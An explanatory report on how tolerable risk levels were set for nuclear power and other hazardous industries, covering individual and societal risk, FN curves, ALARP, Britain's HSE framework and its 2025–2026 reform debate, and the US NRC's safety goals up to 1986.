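# Who fixed tolerable risk levels in nuclear, major-hazard and aviation regulation

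## What a tolerable risk level is and how one gets fixed

A tolerable risk level is a stated level of risk that the rules for a hazardous industry allow in view of the industry's benefits, provided that operators keep the risk under control. An accident at a nuclear power station, at a chemical plant, on an offshore oil platform or on an airliner can kill many people, and engineering cannot eliminate that risk. A country that wants the electricity, the chemicals or the flights has to live with some chance of disaster. Several industries have a tolerable level written down as a number. Depending on the industry and the country, that number was set by a regulator, a commission, ministers and parliament, the operators themselves, a committee of industry and regulators, or an international body.

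"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, drew the distinction in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep watching it and to reduce it further where possible, whereas people who accept a risk are content to leave it as it is.

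### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a particular person, usually someone at a stated place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter, defines it as the yearly chance of the accident multiplied by the chance that the accident kills that person. If a tank ruptures once in 100,000 years on average, and a rupture kills one in ten of the people at the site fence, the individual risk at the fence is one in a million a year. Dutch regulators calculate it for an imaginary unprotected person who never leaves the spot. This gives each place a risk level, which planners can draw on a map as contours.

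A one-in-a-million annual risk of death is very small for the person who bears it. HSE estimated the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about that level, and TU Delft estimates that constant exposure to a risk of this size shortens an average life by about one day. Across a population, the expected deaths add up. If all 50,000 inhabitants of a town bear the risk, the expected number of deaths is 50,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

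That average can be the same for very different hazards. In one town of 50,000 people, a hazard might kill one resident about every 20 years. In another town of the same size, it might kill everyone at once, about once in a million years. Individual risk and the long-run average number of deaths are the same in both towns, but hardly anyone would consider the hazards equivalent. They differ in societal risk (called group risk in Dutch policy), which is the yearly chance of accidents that kill many people at once.

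The surroundings of a site can make the same difference. A chlorine tank in farmland might have 10 people within reach of its gas cloud, while an identical tank beside a housing estate has 5,000. If each tank bursts once in a million years and kills everybody within reach, the individual risk is one in a million a year at both sites, but the accident beside the estate kills 500 times as many people. A rule that limits only individual risk would treat the two tanks alike. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for plants under the British regulations on major accident hazards (COMAH), states that identical installations in different surroundings have the same hazard range but different consequences.

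Regulators usually show societal risk on an FN curve, a graph of how often, per year, they expect accidents that kill N or more people. HSE counted about one fire a year in Great Britain that killed ten or more, so the curve for British fires passes through a frequency of 1 at N = 10. To make a criterion out of the graph, someone draws a line that the curve should stay under. The usual formula is

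F ≤ C / N^α

where F is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, C is the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and α sets how steeply the line falls. With α = 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With α = 2 it must be a hundred times as rare.

The choice of α can decide whether a plant passes. For example, a plant might have three possible accidents: one that kills 1 person once in 2,000 years, one that kills 10 once in 20,000 years, and one that kills 100 once in 200,000 years. Adding up the frequencies from the deadliest accident downwards gives the plant's curve. The table shows this curve beside two lines that both start at 1 in 1,000.

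| Deaths (at least) | The plant, per year | Line with α = 1 | Line with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The plant passes easily with α = 1, but with α = 2, the value used in the Dutch line for hazardous installations, it exceeds the limit at 100 deaths by a factor of 50.

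### Limits, guidance values and ALARP

A limit is a value that nobody may exceed, with a legal consequence for anyone who does. If the limit on a neighbour's individual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and a plant's calculated risk is 1 in 8,000, the operator has to reduce the risk or stop operating. A guidance value is one that decision-makers must consider or aim for but may depart from, usually with reasons. An authority with a guidance value of 1 in 100,000 could still approve a plant at 1 in 80,000 if it explained why. The Dutch FN line is a guidance value, but according to TU Delft, the authorities must justify the risk even when a plant stays under the line.

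ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is a duty to go on reducing risk below the limit until the next safety measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, summarized the duty as two questions for an operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it?

Suppose a £2 million water curtain would save an expected 0.01 lives a year for 20 years, or 0.2 lives in all. In 2008 HSE valued each statistical death avoided at about £1.65 million, so the benefit would be £330,000 and the curtain would cost about six times that. For risks between the intolerable and the broadly acceptable, HSE assumed that operators should spend at least as much as the benefit. The multiple would rise as the risk neared the intolerable level, and HSE mentioned ten times the benefit as a possible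 ceiling. An operator might therefore have to buy the curtain if its risk was close to intolerable, but not if it was far below that level. HSE admitted it was unclear how the multiple should rise in between, so a good deal depends on inspectors' judgement.

### How the numbers became possible

For the first decades of nuclear power, regulators accepted some residual risk without stating how much. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to work out what that meant. Its engineers postulated severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several independent layers of defence. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that nobody quantified the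 remaining risk or directly addressed how safe was safe enough.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, traces attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster back to 1950, when an AEC safety committee noted that a proven one-in-a-million chance would settle its worries. General Electric, which ran the reactors in question, had too little operating experience and computing power to produce a convincing figure. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people, and the AEC had only a poll of experts to support its assurance that the probability was "exceedingly low". The AEC did not publish two further estimates from the mid-1960s, which differed widely. One put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of reactor operation, and the other ranged from one in 100 million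 to one in 10 million billion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Containment and Siting of Nuclear Power Plants* records the agency's April 1967 symposium in Vienna, where F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed that safety assessors examine the whole range of possible accidents, each with its own frequency and consequence, instead of arguing about a few worst cases. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Farmer suggested a ceiling of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year, together with a limit line on a graph of how often an accident might happen against how much radioactive iodine-131 it would release.

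On logarithmic scales, Farmer's line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. Large accidents were therefore allowed to contribute less to the total risk than small ones. Farmer chose this slope because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, which removed the extra penalty on large accidents. Farmer's graph showed iodine releases rather than deaths, so it was not yet an FN curve. To convert it into one, an analyst needed to know the population and conditions around each site.

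The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, introduced a method for estimating the frequencies. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. His team started from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and followed each path that events could take as the safety systems worked or failed. For each system they drew a "fault tree", a diagram that breaks the system's failure down into failures of valves, pumps and power supplies, for which some data existed. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path to a meltdown has a frequency of one in 100,000 a year. Multiplying the figures like this is valid only if the failures are independent. If a fire can disable the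 main system and its backup together, the true frequency is higher.

The team estimated a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for car accidents. Its graphs of frequency against fatalities placed 100 reactors far below fires, air crashes and dam failures. However, the graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident, and critics objected that they compared well-measured risks with very uncertain ones. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. Yet the draft had also estimated the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000, far above the one in a million that experts had assumed, and had traced much of the danger to small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 supported these findings, and Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses behind it.

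Dutch work on flood standards, which dates back to the 1950s, attached numbers to disasters before nuclear engineers did. Flood risks could be extrapolated from records of past floods, but American commercial reactors had never had a serious release of radioactivity when Rasmussen's team began. The team's method let a regulator estimate the likelihood of an accident that had not happened yet, but nobody could check the estimate by observation. Wellock points out that confirming one AEC target, one in ten million a year, would take generations of operating experience. Whether a plant meets such a target therefore depends on who does the calculation and who reviews it.

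### The steps in fixing a level

Fixing a tolerable risk level takes several separate steps.

1. Someone proposes a measure and a number.
2. Someone justifies the number, for example by comparison with other risks or by the cost of doing better.
3. Someone hears objections, from the industry, from independent experts or from the people at risk.
4. Someone with authority adopts the number and settles its legal force.
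5. Someone applies it to a particular plant, aircraft or piece of land.
6. Someone revises it, after an accident, new evidence or a change in what people expect.

One body can hold all six, but often several share them. At the Vienna symposium, Adams and Stone, of the British electricity generating board, proposed individual risk as the test for reactor sites and left the numerical limit to the government. They suggested justifying the limit on the grounds that nobody would notice an added risk smaller than the existing differences in death rates between the parts of the United Kingdom. In Canada in 1978, an inter-organisational working group drafted a criterion for reactors that required a nearby resident's chance of a lethal radiation dose to stay below one in a million per reactor-year. The group submitted it to the Atomic Energy Control Board for public comment.

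The Canadian draft also shows how much the fifth step can matter. It barred applicants from assuming that a special safety system would fail less than one time in 1,000, even if their own estimate was lower. Without that rule, an applicant could have met the same one-in-a-million target with a less safe plant by using an optimistic estimate.

### Why the choice is a value judgement

Calculation can show how large a risk is but not how much risk is worth bearing, partly because the people who bear the risk are often not the people who benefit. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people who live nearby and serves others further away. Even if the two groups agreed on every probability, they could disagree about whether the dam's benefits justify the risk.

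Regulators also have to choose how to measure harm. A death from radiation is usually a cancer death decades after exposure. HSE estimates that such a death shortens life by about 15 years, compared with about 35 for a death in an accident. If a regulator counts lost years instead of deaths, the cancer death has 15/35, or 0.43, of the weight of the accidental death rather than equal weight, and the calculated risk from a given release falls by more than half.

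Some engineers have tried to derive tolerable risk levels from accident statistics. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used historical data to draw curves of the risk that society seemed to accept for a given benefit. Griesmeyer and Okrent objected that this assumes people knew what risks they ran and accepted them, and that neither assumption generally holds. A Dutch flood-defence committee also started from a statistic, young men's yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in traffic. It multiplied this by a "policy factor", which ranged from 100 for mountaineering to 0.01 for a factory that its neighbours did not choose and do not profit from. The factor is a judgement about consent and benefit, and it varies ten-thousandfold, so the result depends more on that judgement than on the traffic statistic.

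Several of the bodies that produced the numbers said that others should decide whether to accept the risks. Rasmussen's team did not judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable and left that to "a broader segment of society". HSE said Parliament and the public should weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks.

Many experts disagreed. According to HSE, many thought such figures too uncertain and too hard for the public to grasp, while others believed that most people only want to hear that there is no risk, and that public discussion stirs up objections to things that do not really bother them. Starr complained of "nuclear hypochondriacs". Some evidence supports them. Griesmeyer and Okrent cite studies in which lay people's perceptions differed systematically from measured risks, and others in which the wording and order of survey questions strongly influenced the answers. They also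 warn that rules based on perceived risk alone would misdirect safety spending.

These are good reasons not to set a level by opinion poll, but weaker reasons to leave it to experts, who on the same evidence are also prone to bias, particularly towards underestimating risk. When the AEC asked how often a reactor's emergency shutdown might fail after a routine disturbance, General Electric claimed odds of less than one in 400 trillion; experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Estimating a probability is also a different task from deciding what risk to tolerate. A person who cannot picture one in 100,000 can still understand that it is a tenth of the average risk of dying on the roads, and can have a view on whether a nearby power station is worth that risk.

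## British nuclear power: limits published by the regulator for comment

Britain's tolerable risk levels for nuclear power began with the planning inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk. He wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that a published document would give the public, experts and Parliament something to respond to.

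Layfield was asking HSE to write down and defend the safety standard it already applied when deciding whether a nuclear station could operate. HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate granted site licences, attached conditions to them and could order changes. The Health and Safety Commission oversaw HSE. The Employment Secretary appointed the Commission's chairman, and its nine other members represented employers, workers, local councils and the public. By law the Commission could not instruct HSE on a particular licence, although a minister could.

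### Twenty-four comments and an inquiry

HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* on 4 February 1988. In March, Viscount Davidson told the House of Lords that it was a contribution to public discussion and that the inquiry into the next station, Hinkley Point C, would scrutinise it, according to Hansard (1988), Parliament's official record. By 27 July, 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments, according to a written answer from the Energy Secretary (Hansard, 1988). The Commission had given ministers its response on 26 July. It agreed with its expert committee on nuclear safety that the proposed levels should be tolerable for the present and planned pressurised water reactors, provided that strict regulation continued.

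The public could not read the 24 comments until months after the Commission had reached its conclusion. HSE dates their publication to November 1988, but a minister quoted in Hansard (1989) gave the date as 9 January 1989.

HSE could fairly claim to have shown its reasoning, invited objections and published the ones it received. This was a real change, because discussion of industrial risk had until then largely been left to experts. But 24 responses from a country of about 57 million people cannot count as public consent. Nobody chose the respondents to represent anyone else, and those who did not respond may have agreed, been indifferent or not known the document existed.

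Michael Barnes QC, the inspector at the Hinkley Point inquiry, examined HSE's document closely and broadly accepted it as a clear and accurate account, but he wanted stricter figures. HSE revised the document in 1992 and credited its main new number to him. It said that it had taken the written comments into account, but it did not attribute any number to them. The working group for the revision consisted of HSE officials and outside experts, including a psychologist, a specialist in software reliability, the head of the radiation protection board and the chairman of an industrial gas company. None of the members HSE named represented people living near a power station.

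### Three regions and four numbers

HSE divided risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is intolerable, and the operator has to reduce it or stop, even if the cost would put the company out of business. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for improvements as long as the operator keeps it that low. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

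| Yearly risk of death | How HSE used it | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should run | The riskiest groups in mining, construction and offshore oil |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | Barnes's proposed limit |
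| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | The risk of electrocution at home |

The ALARP duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The numerical limits are regulatory policy and do not appear in the Act. The inspectorate applied them through licensing, since an operator needed a safety case that satisfied it.

HSE based the worker limit of 1 in 1,000 a year on the risks of the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk. Most radiation workers were far below that level. HSE assumed that each millisievert (mSv), a unit of radiation dose, adds 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A typical dose of 1 to 5 mSv a year therefore meant a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. On the same assumption, the risk at 20 mSv, now the legal limit for workers, is 1 in 1,000. The law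 in 1992 still allowed 50 mSv, or 1 in 400, although the Commission had issued guidance that in effect held workers to 20.

Basing a limit on the risks of existing jobs has the weakness that Griesmeyer and Okrent saw in Starr's curves of historical risk. People who run a risk have not necessarily accepted it, since a roofer or a coalface worker may have had few other jobs to choose from.

HSE set the limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers. Workers know about the risk and have some choice about it, while neighbours have no choice and some are unusually susceptible to radiation. These are reasons for a lower limit, but HSE offered no calculation to show why it should be ten times lower rather than five or fifty. It noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads, which makes the number easier to picture but does not justify it.

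Barnes proposed a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE read this as his condition for accepting Hinkley Point C, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large plant in any industry. It adopted his figure only as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, where it considered the level broadly achievable. HSE used the benchmark as guidance. It expected most people near a station to face a risk at or near 1 in a million, but said that "a handful could be a little above" the benchmark.

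HSE rejected another of Barnes's proposals, an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 for the workers at a plant, because an average depends on who is counted. Suppose 500 radiation workers run an average risk of 1 in 4,000, so the plant fails the test. If the operator also counts 500 office staff who receive almost no radiation, the average falls to about 1 in 8,000 and the plant passes, although nobody is any safer. HSE thought the figure useful as a check for managers but not as a standard.

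### Gross disproportion

In the middle region, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE treated this as multiplying the benefit by a factor that increases with the risk. The courts had never set the factor, and according to HSE neither the regulator nor the industry wanted them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers.

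*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, describes a rule of thumb that developed anyway, with a factor of ten at the upper level of risk and a factor of one at the lower.

Layfield had wanted the safety levels to be based on cost-benefit analysis as far as practicable, but the inspectorate found it of little use in assessing designs. Estimates of very rare accidents were too uncertain, and designers changed so many things at once in response to inspectors' questions that nobody could isolate the cost of a particular safety demand. Most ALARP arguments are still qualitative, according to Fingleton, so there is often no calculated benefit to which the multiplier can be applied.

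### Canvey Island and the Thames Barrier

The limits on individual risk left out the wider damage from a large nuclear accident. Ideally, HSE would have added up the deaths, lost land and social disruption and weighted the total by its probability, but it had no agreed way to do this. Instead, it chose one large accident as a reference point and compared it with other disasters that Britain took precautions against.

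One comparison was with the oil, gas and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. An HSE survey had led to safety improvements there, after which experts put the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries at about 1 in 5,000 a year. The other was with the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. Its specification required the chance of a tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that Britain would tolerate a chance of a major disaster of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year when it had little choice about the risk, and that the country aimed for 1 in 5,000 where possible. Since the country could choose whether to have nuclear power, society might reasonably demand a lower risk from it.

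HSE then chose a nuclear accident to compare with the possible one at Canvey, and judged that one killing between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or eventually, would be roughly as bad. Contaminated land and the public's particular fear of radiation would make it worse than other accidents with the same death toll, but most of the victims would die of cancer years later and so lose fewer years of life. HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors would together be about as likely to cause this accident as Canvey was to cause the other. Dividing 1 in 5,000 a year among them gives between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year for each reactor.

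These comparisons are weak grounds for a limit. The Canvey figure was based on expert judgement, and HSE thought it more likely to be too high than too low. If the true risk was lower, a nuclear programme that matched the estimate would be more dangerous than Canvey. The figure also described the risk that remained after improvements, and the people of Canvey had not necessarily agreed to that risk. HSE pointed out in its defence that the Canvey work had been through public inquiries and debate in Parliament. An advisory committee on dangerous substances later reused the estimate, setting its limit for a local community at a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 500 deaths.

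The 1988 document had used this kind of reasoning to derive a limit for the whole nuclear programme, under which one considerable accident in 10,000 years from all the reactors together would be just tolerable. In 1992 HSE replaced it with a limit on the risk of a major accident at any one plant. HSE explained that nobody knew the risks of future designs, that competing companies might propose stations, and that government would have to decide on them one at a time.

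The risk estimates also changed. In 1988 HSE put the risk from 20 modern reactors at about a tenth of Canvey's, or 1 in 50,000 a year, which was well within the programme limit. That calculation took little account of human error. The 1992 estimate took more account of it and put the risk from 20 to 50 reactors at a level similar to Canvey's, or about 1 in 5,000 a year. If both documents meant accidents of about the same size, the estimated risk had risen from a fifth of the old limit to twice that limit. HSE did not give this as a reason for changing the limit.

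A limit per plant is easier to apply, but it does not cap the total risk. If each plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a major accident, the combined yearly chance is about 1 in 10,000 for ten plants and about 1 in 2,000 for 50. HSE accepted that there must be some maximum number of reactors, but left government to judge the total risk on a broad estimate, together with the benefits of nuclear power.

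HSE concluded that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against the risks was a matter for Parliament and the public. But by publishing a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 for any plant, whatever its benefits, HSE had already made a judgement about how much risk those benefits could justify. Parliament did not pursue the question very actively. When the MP Paul Flynn asked in February 1989 for a government study of HSE's document, the minister replied in Hansard only that the comments had been published.

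### From nuclear power to every industry

HSE soon drew on the framework outside nuclear power, in its advice on planning near chemical sites and its proposals for offshore safety cases. In 2001 it extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (R2P2).

William Holmes, an HSE official writing in a personal capacity while R2P2 was still a consultation draft, explained the framework's appeal in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. He wrote that regulators can set standards by giving everyone an equal right to a minimum level of protection, by comparing costs with benefits, or by requiring the best available technology. Each has a drawback when used alone. Cost-benefit analysis can leave a few people with very high risks, for instance, and a technology rule can make a furniture workshop meet the standards of a microchip factory. The tolerability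 framework combines the three approaches. An upper limit protects every individual, and below it operators compare costs with benefits, starting from good practice.

R2P2 also gave more weight to what it called societal concerns. Even if the risk to each individual is small, a hazard may need stricter control because it could kill many people at once, its risks fall unfairly or people do not trust those in charge.

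The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear licensing from HSE, still works from this framework. ONR (2017) links the regulator's decision-making to R2P2. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, contain nine numerical targets, each with two values. One value, the Basic Safety Level, marks the edge of the unacceptable region. A new plant should at least meet it, and an existing plant that does not may have to close unless the operator has a plan to reduce the risk quickly. Two of these levels, 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public, are also legal limits.

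The Basic Safety Objective marks the point at which ONR considers further scrutiny a poor use of its inspectors' time. For the public, it follows from the one-in-a-million level and the assumed cancer risk from radiation:

(1 in 1,000,000) ÷ (5 in 100,000 per mSv) = 0.02 mSv a year

The operator's duty does not stop there. If a further improvement is reasonably practicable, the law still requires it.

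### The Taskforce's criticism

The most forceful recent criticism came from Fingleton's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up in 2025 to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. Fingleton thought the framework could be highly effective, but he complained that regulators and operators had concentrated on "as low as" and forgotten "reasonably practicable", so that requirements under ALARP only ever got tighter.

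Fingleton's main example was the 0.02 mSv objective. People in Britain receive about 2.7 mSv a year on average, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. Operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of up to 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. He concluded that Britain was paying for dose reductions that had no meaningful health benefit.

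The comparison with natural radiation is less decisive than it looks. HSE argued in 1992 that people rightly demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them than for risks they choose or cannot avoid. The regulator's 2006 update of its principles is better evidence that targets tighten as performance improves. The update lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had barely changed. If the regulator lowers the target each time performance improves, the target no longer shows what risk is tolerable.

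Defenders of the objectives reply that these bind nobody and that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking questions. Fingleton answered that the principles also describe the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that operators and the regulator therefore treat them as targets. An operator who expects an argument with the regulator may find it cheaper to install the extra equipment.

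The designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor added expensive air filters during the British assessment. The filters reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the reduction is 0.0001 mSv a year, which lowers a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million. Even if 10,000 neighbours all received the full benefit for 60 years, the filters would prevent an expected 0.003 deaths. At £1.8 million per death prevented, roughly the Treasury value that Fingleton's report implies, that is worth about £5,400. Multiplying by ten for gross disproportion gives £54,000.

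Fingleton did not state what the filters cost, and he left out references to the evidence behind his case studies so that contributors could speak openly. Readers therefore cannot check whether the cases are typical. The Taskforce also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Still, ONR, the regulator, partly agrees with him and has acknowledged examples in which industry or regulators interpreted the legal duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a study for the regulator, suggested that ONR learn more about the costs of its decisions and refine its guidance on gross disproportion.

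The legal test was also uncertain. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the judgment in *Quantum v Baker*, which called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. Fingleton recommended replacing the test with a simple proportionality test, which would consider the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost, and whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. The last factor would mean that decisions about individual safety measures took account of the benefits of nuclear power, which the existing test leaves out.

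### Who should define "tolerable"?

Fingleton's most important recommendation was that ministers, rather than regulators, should define tolerable risk. He argued that this decision depends on how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power, and that government had left it to regulators. He also wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to.

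Having ministers set the tolerable level of risk is consistent with HSE's statement about Parliament and the public, and voters can remove ministers but not inspectors. However, ministers also want the power stations built and may be paying for them. A level they set while trying to cut a project's cost is less credible than one they set in advance for every applicant, with published reasons.

The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), was more cautious on this point. Ministers would convene an independent expert panel, due to report by June 2026, to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector rather than write the definition themselves, and would step in if the result fell short. The response ruled out changes to the framework, the legal dose limits or the assumption that cancer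 risk rises in proportion to dose. It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, whereas Fingleton had wanted to drop the test.

Those exclusions leave little room to change the 0.02 mSv figure. With the radiation assumption fixed, an objective of 0.1 mSv corresponds to a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, five times the level that HSE called broadly acceptable. For an objective that high, the panel would have to defend a higher level of risk for nuclear power, or regulators would have to stop deriving the objective from the broadly acceptable level.

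The government also planned to give ONR a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. In 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), barristers asked how far the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study energy policy, argued in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption, play down safety risks and deny that there are trade-offs. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the King's Speech of May 2026 promised a bill to carry out the reforms.

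ONR again invited public comment on 27 July 2026, when it opened an eight-week consultation on its revised Safety Assessment Principles, as nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) reported. It expected to publish the final version in December.

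## American nuclear power: the Commission's safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, 32 years after Congress required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. Until then, the regulator generally presumed that a plant was safe enough if it complied with the regulations. Operators knew what to build, but this presumption gave nobody a way to judge whether the regulations were too lax or too strict.

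Regulators had suggested numbers before. In 1973 staff of the NRC's predecessor proposed that a serious accident, defined as one that exceeded the radiation doses in the siting rules, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert body that Congress had created to advise on reactor hazards, suggested the same frequency to Congress but a quite different level of safety, because it applied the number to a much worse accident, comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

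The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made the question urgent. That May, the ACRS urged the NRC to consider numerical goals. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC promised a policy statement that would also cover how it weighed safety against cost.

### The advisory committee's proposal and its rivals

In October 1980 the ACRS sent the Commission a trial scheme covering the frequency of dangerous conditions inside the reactor, the risk to the most exposed neighbours and the total number of deaths. For each, it proposed an upper limit, above which the regulator should not accept a plant, and a lower goal.

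The committee set its limit on cancer deaths by comparing nuclear power with coal. It used an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, which is slightly more electricity than a large reactor produces in a year. It set the nuclear limit at the bottom of that range, 10 deaths for the same output, and the goal at 2.

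The committee set limits five times stricter for deaths soon after an accident than for later deaths from cancer. It also gave disasters extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, a "risk aversion" coefficient, so that one accident with 100 early deaths counted as much as about 251 accidents with one each. Even a plant that met the limits would have to make further improvements if they cost no more than $1 million per cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted. The NRC's history of the goals describes choosing such criteria as a mainly social and political task, although a committee of technical experts made the first attempt.

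The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade association, suggested a ceiling of 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts of capacity. On this measure it was much stricter than the ACRS goal, which would allow about 1.8 cancer deaths for the roughly 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours that 1,000 megawatts produces running all year. But the Forum did not want the NRC to make risk estimates a licence condition for individual plants, and it proposed a low limit on safety spending. Operators would spend up to $100 to avoid one person-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose (one person receiving 1 rem, or ten people receiving 0.1 rem each). The Forum calculated that this was about $1 million per life saved.

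Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that owners afraid of losing an expensive plant would often make it safer than the public would demand. The regulator could then concentrate on containment buildings and remote sites, which protect the neighbours but not the investment, and check that companies acted in their own interest. The argument is reasonable for meltdowns, which ruin the reactor, but the same incentive did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

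Two engineers at General Atomic, Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell, offered a choice of limits, and engineering could not determine which to use. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a "balanced" policy would allow 100 eventual cancer deaths, and a policy that emphasised risk would allow 0.1.

### Two workshops, a draft and a trial

The NRC held workshops in Palo Alto in April 1981 and at Harpers Ferry in July, with participants from industry, public interest groups and universities. The first used the ACRS scheme as one of its examples, and the second discussed a draft set of goals. The Commission published a proposal for comment in February 1982. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper by the NRC's executive director, records four public meetings that year.

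The proposal set out two qualitative goals and several numerical guidelines. No individual should bear a significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways to generate electricity. The main numerical guideline limited the added risk of death near a plant to 0.1 percent of the risk people already faced. The Commission then revised the proposal twice.

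| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death within 1 mile | 0.1 percent of other accident risks | Same, for an average individual | Same as 1983 |
| Cancer death | 0.1 percent of other cancer risks, within 50 miles | Same | Same, within 10 miles |
| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | Dropped |
| Spending guideline | $1,000 per person-rem, for improvements beyond the goals | $1,000, mainly for plants that miss a goal | Dropped |
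| "As low as reasonably achievable" | Part of the societal goal | Dropped | Dropped |

The spending guideline was ten times the Forum's figure, but under the 1983 change, plants that met all the goals would no longer have to use the guideline to consider further improvements. The ACRS had wanted operators to keep considering improvements even after meeting the goals.

The Commission tried the 1983 version for two years, during which the goals had no legal force. NRC staff could not use them in licensing, nobody could litigate them in the Commission's hearings, and applicants did not have to calculate their plants' risk. Licensing still depended only on compliance with the existing regulations.

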